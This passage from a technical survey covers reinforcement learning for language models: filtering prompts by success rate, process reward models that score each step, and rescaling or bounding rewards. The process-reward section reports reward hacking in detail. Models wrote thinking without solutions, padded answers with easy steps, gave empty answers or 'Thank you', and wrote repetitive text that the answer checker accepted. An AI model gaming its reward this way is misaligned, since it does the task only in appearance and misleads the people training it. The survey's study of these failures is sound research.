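One remedy is to train only on prompts that the language model sometimes but not always gets right. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that samples 16 answers per prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Four other changes to the training raised the score to 42 per cent, and discarding those prompts then raised it to 50 per cent.

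Bae and colleagues went further and kept only prompts with intermediate success rates. Their table of average scores on five mathematics tests shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Prompts kept, by share of correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 26.3 |
| All except 0% and 100% | 27.3 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |
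| All except 0% | 24.9 |
| All except 100% | 24.2 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only prompts between 30 and 70 per cent raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. With the strictest filter, the smaller model beat plain GRPO's best result in less than half as many updates. However, that filter rejects so many prompts that each batch can take much longer to fill.

In the last two rows of the table, the average fell by up to two points when some groups with identical scores were discarded. This is hard to explain, because such groups provide no training signal and discarding them should do little harm. Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance between rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Chance may also play a part. On one of the five tests, a single problem appears to be worth 3.3 points, so small differences between averages are weak evidence.

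Their theoretical argument for a 50 per cent success rate also has a gap. They state that the KL divergence between the starting and optimal policies is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this expression gives 12.5, but their own exact formula gives a divergence of 4.3. At that β, the exact divergence is largest when p is about 0.1. The expression approximates the divergence well only when the penalty is strong. The gradient bound in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* is a better reason to prefer evenly mixed groups.

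Discarding uniform groups doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it raised the objective the algorithm optimises but didn't improve accuracy on the task, and it used substantially more computation.

Filtering also leaves the hardest prompts unlearned, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues. If the language model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, 85 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and the filter discards those groups. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers sampled for each prompt. With 200 attempts at the same problem, the chance of at least one success is 87 per cent.

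*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other approaches, including GRESO, which saves computation by skipping prompts it predicts will be uninformative. Another, RL-ZVP, keeps groups with identical scores and calculates an advantage from how uncertain the language model was about each word or word fragment. This can produce an update when the reward alone would not, but the uncertainty adds no information about which answers are correct.

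### Rewards for each step of an answer

Another remedy is to use a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, much as Popov and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for each stage of stacking. An answer with a wrong result can then still earn credit for its correct steps, so the answers in a group rarely all get the same score.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on steps that people had marked as right or wrong, and used it to train language models in mathematics. With step rewards, the models reached the same accuracy on a standard test in about 30 per cent of the updates they needed with rewards for correct final answers.

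This worked only after Cheng and colleagues changed how the step rewards combine. When they added up the rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five tests was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The process reward model gave high scores to steps in which the language model thought about the problem and low scores to faulty steps in the solution, so the language model learned to write the thinking and leave out the solution.

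A sum of positive rewards also grows with the number of steps. Ten vague steps worth 0.3 each add up to 3.0, while a correct solution with three steps worth 0.9 each gets only 2.7. As with the circling bicycle, the reward has changed which behavior is optimal. Cheng and colleagues therefore judge an answer by its worst step, which gives 0.3 for the vague answer and 0.9 for the correct one.

Training lasted much longer under this rule, but by update 270 the language model was still exploiting the rewards, giving empty answers or writing things like "Thank you." The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so it gave these openings high scores even if nothing followed. Another version compared answers in a way that penalised those with more steps, and the language model put everything into one enormous step.

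The most effective fix was to add rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3 with both kinds of reward, 49.3 with step rewards alone and 48.3 with final-answer rewards alone. Nearly all of the combination's advantage came from one of the five tests, and without that test the three averages are within a point of each other. But the combination also scored 2 to 4 points higher on two other base models.

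Even final-answer rewards didn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, training collapsed within five updates, after the language model began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models wrote nonsensical text and needless steps, and that limiting how much reward an answer can receive reduced both. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the language model added extra solutions to its answers when the reward didn't constrain the answers' format.

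Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem either. *ScalePRM* tried a reward that gave 40 per cent of the weight to the average step score and 60 per cent to the verdict on the whole answer, and the number of steps rose throughout training. If one bad step scores 0 and every other step scores 1, the average is 0.75 with four steps and 0.95 with 20, so the language model can raise its reward by padding the answer with easy steps. Another rule divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the language model trained with it wrote single-step solutions.

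Partial credit can also slow learning without changing the optimal policy. Shang and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model prompts with two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Partial credit also sometimes succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial success rates alone don't determine which reward works better.

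### Stretching and bounding the scores

The simplest way to raise reward variance is to multiply all the rewards by a constant. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but it didn't change the pattern of their results. When the variance is low, noise may dominate the gradient estimated from samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too.

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead spread the scores within each group as far apart as possible, while keeping the same average and permitted range and never reversing the order of two answers. Suppose four equally likely answers score 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjustment changes these scores to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the variance from 0.006 to 0.25. In general, the adjusted scores take at most three different values.

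In tests on a Pythia model with two reward models and four runs for each, this method reached higher true rewards than plain GRPO after the same number of updates, with almost no extra computation. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, another reward model supplied the true reward.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance probably isn't the full explanation. The original scores in the example give advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the adjusted ones give 1, 1, −1 and −1. The updates are about the same size, but the adjusted scores no longer distinguish the best answer from the second best. The method may help by removing small differences that the reward model can't measure reliably. If those differences are real, removing them also removes the reason to prefer the best answer.

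Bounded rewards address a different problem, the exploitation of very high scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at a difference of zero. An answer that matches the reference earns 0.50. A lead of 1 earns 0.73, a lead of 5 earns 0.993 and a lead of 6 earns 0.998. The language model therefore gains a lot by overtaking the reference but almost nothing by raising a score that is already far above it. The curve is also flat far below the reference, so a weak language model whose answers all score there gets nearly the same reward for each of them.

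With one reference answer, the sigmoid preserves the ranking of answers but can change the ranking of policies. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 1 above the reference, while a risky one scores 5 above it half the time and 1 below it otherwise. On average, the risky policy scores 2 above the reference and the cautious one 1 above. After the sigmoid, the risky policy averages 0.63 and the cautious one 0.73.
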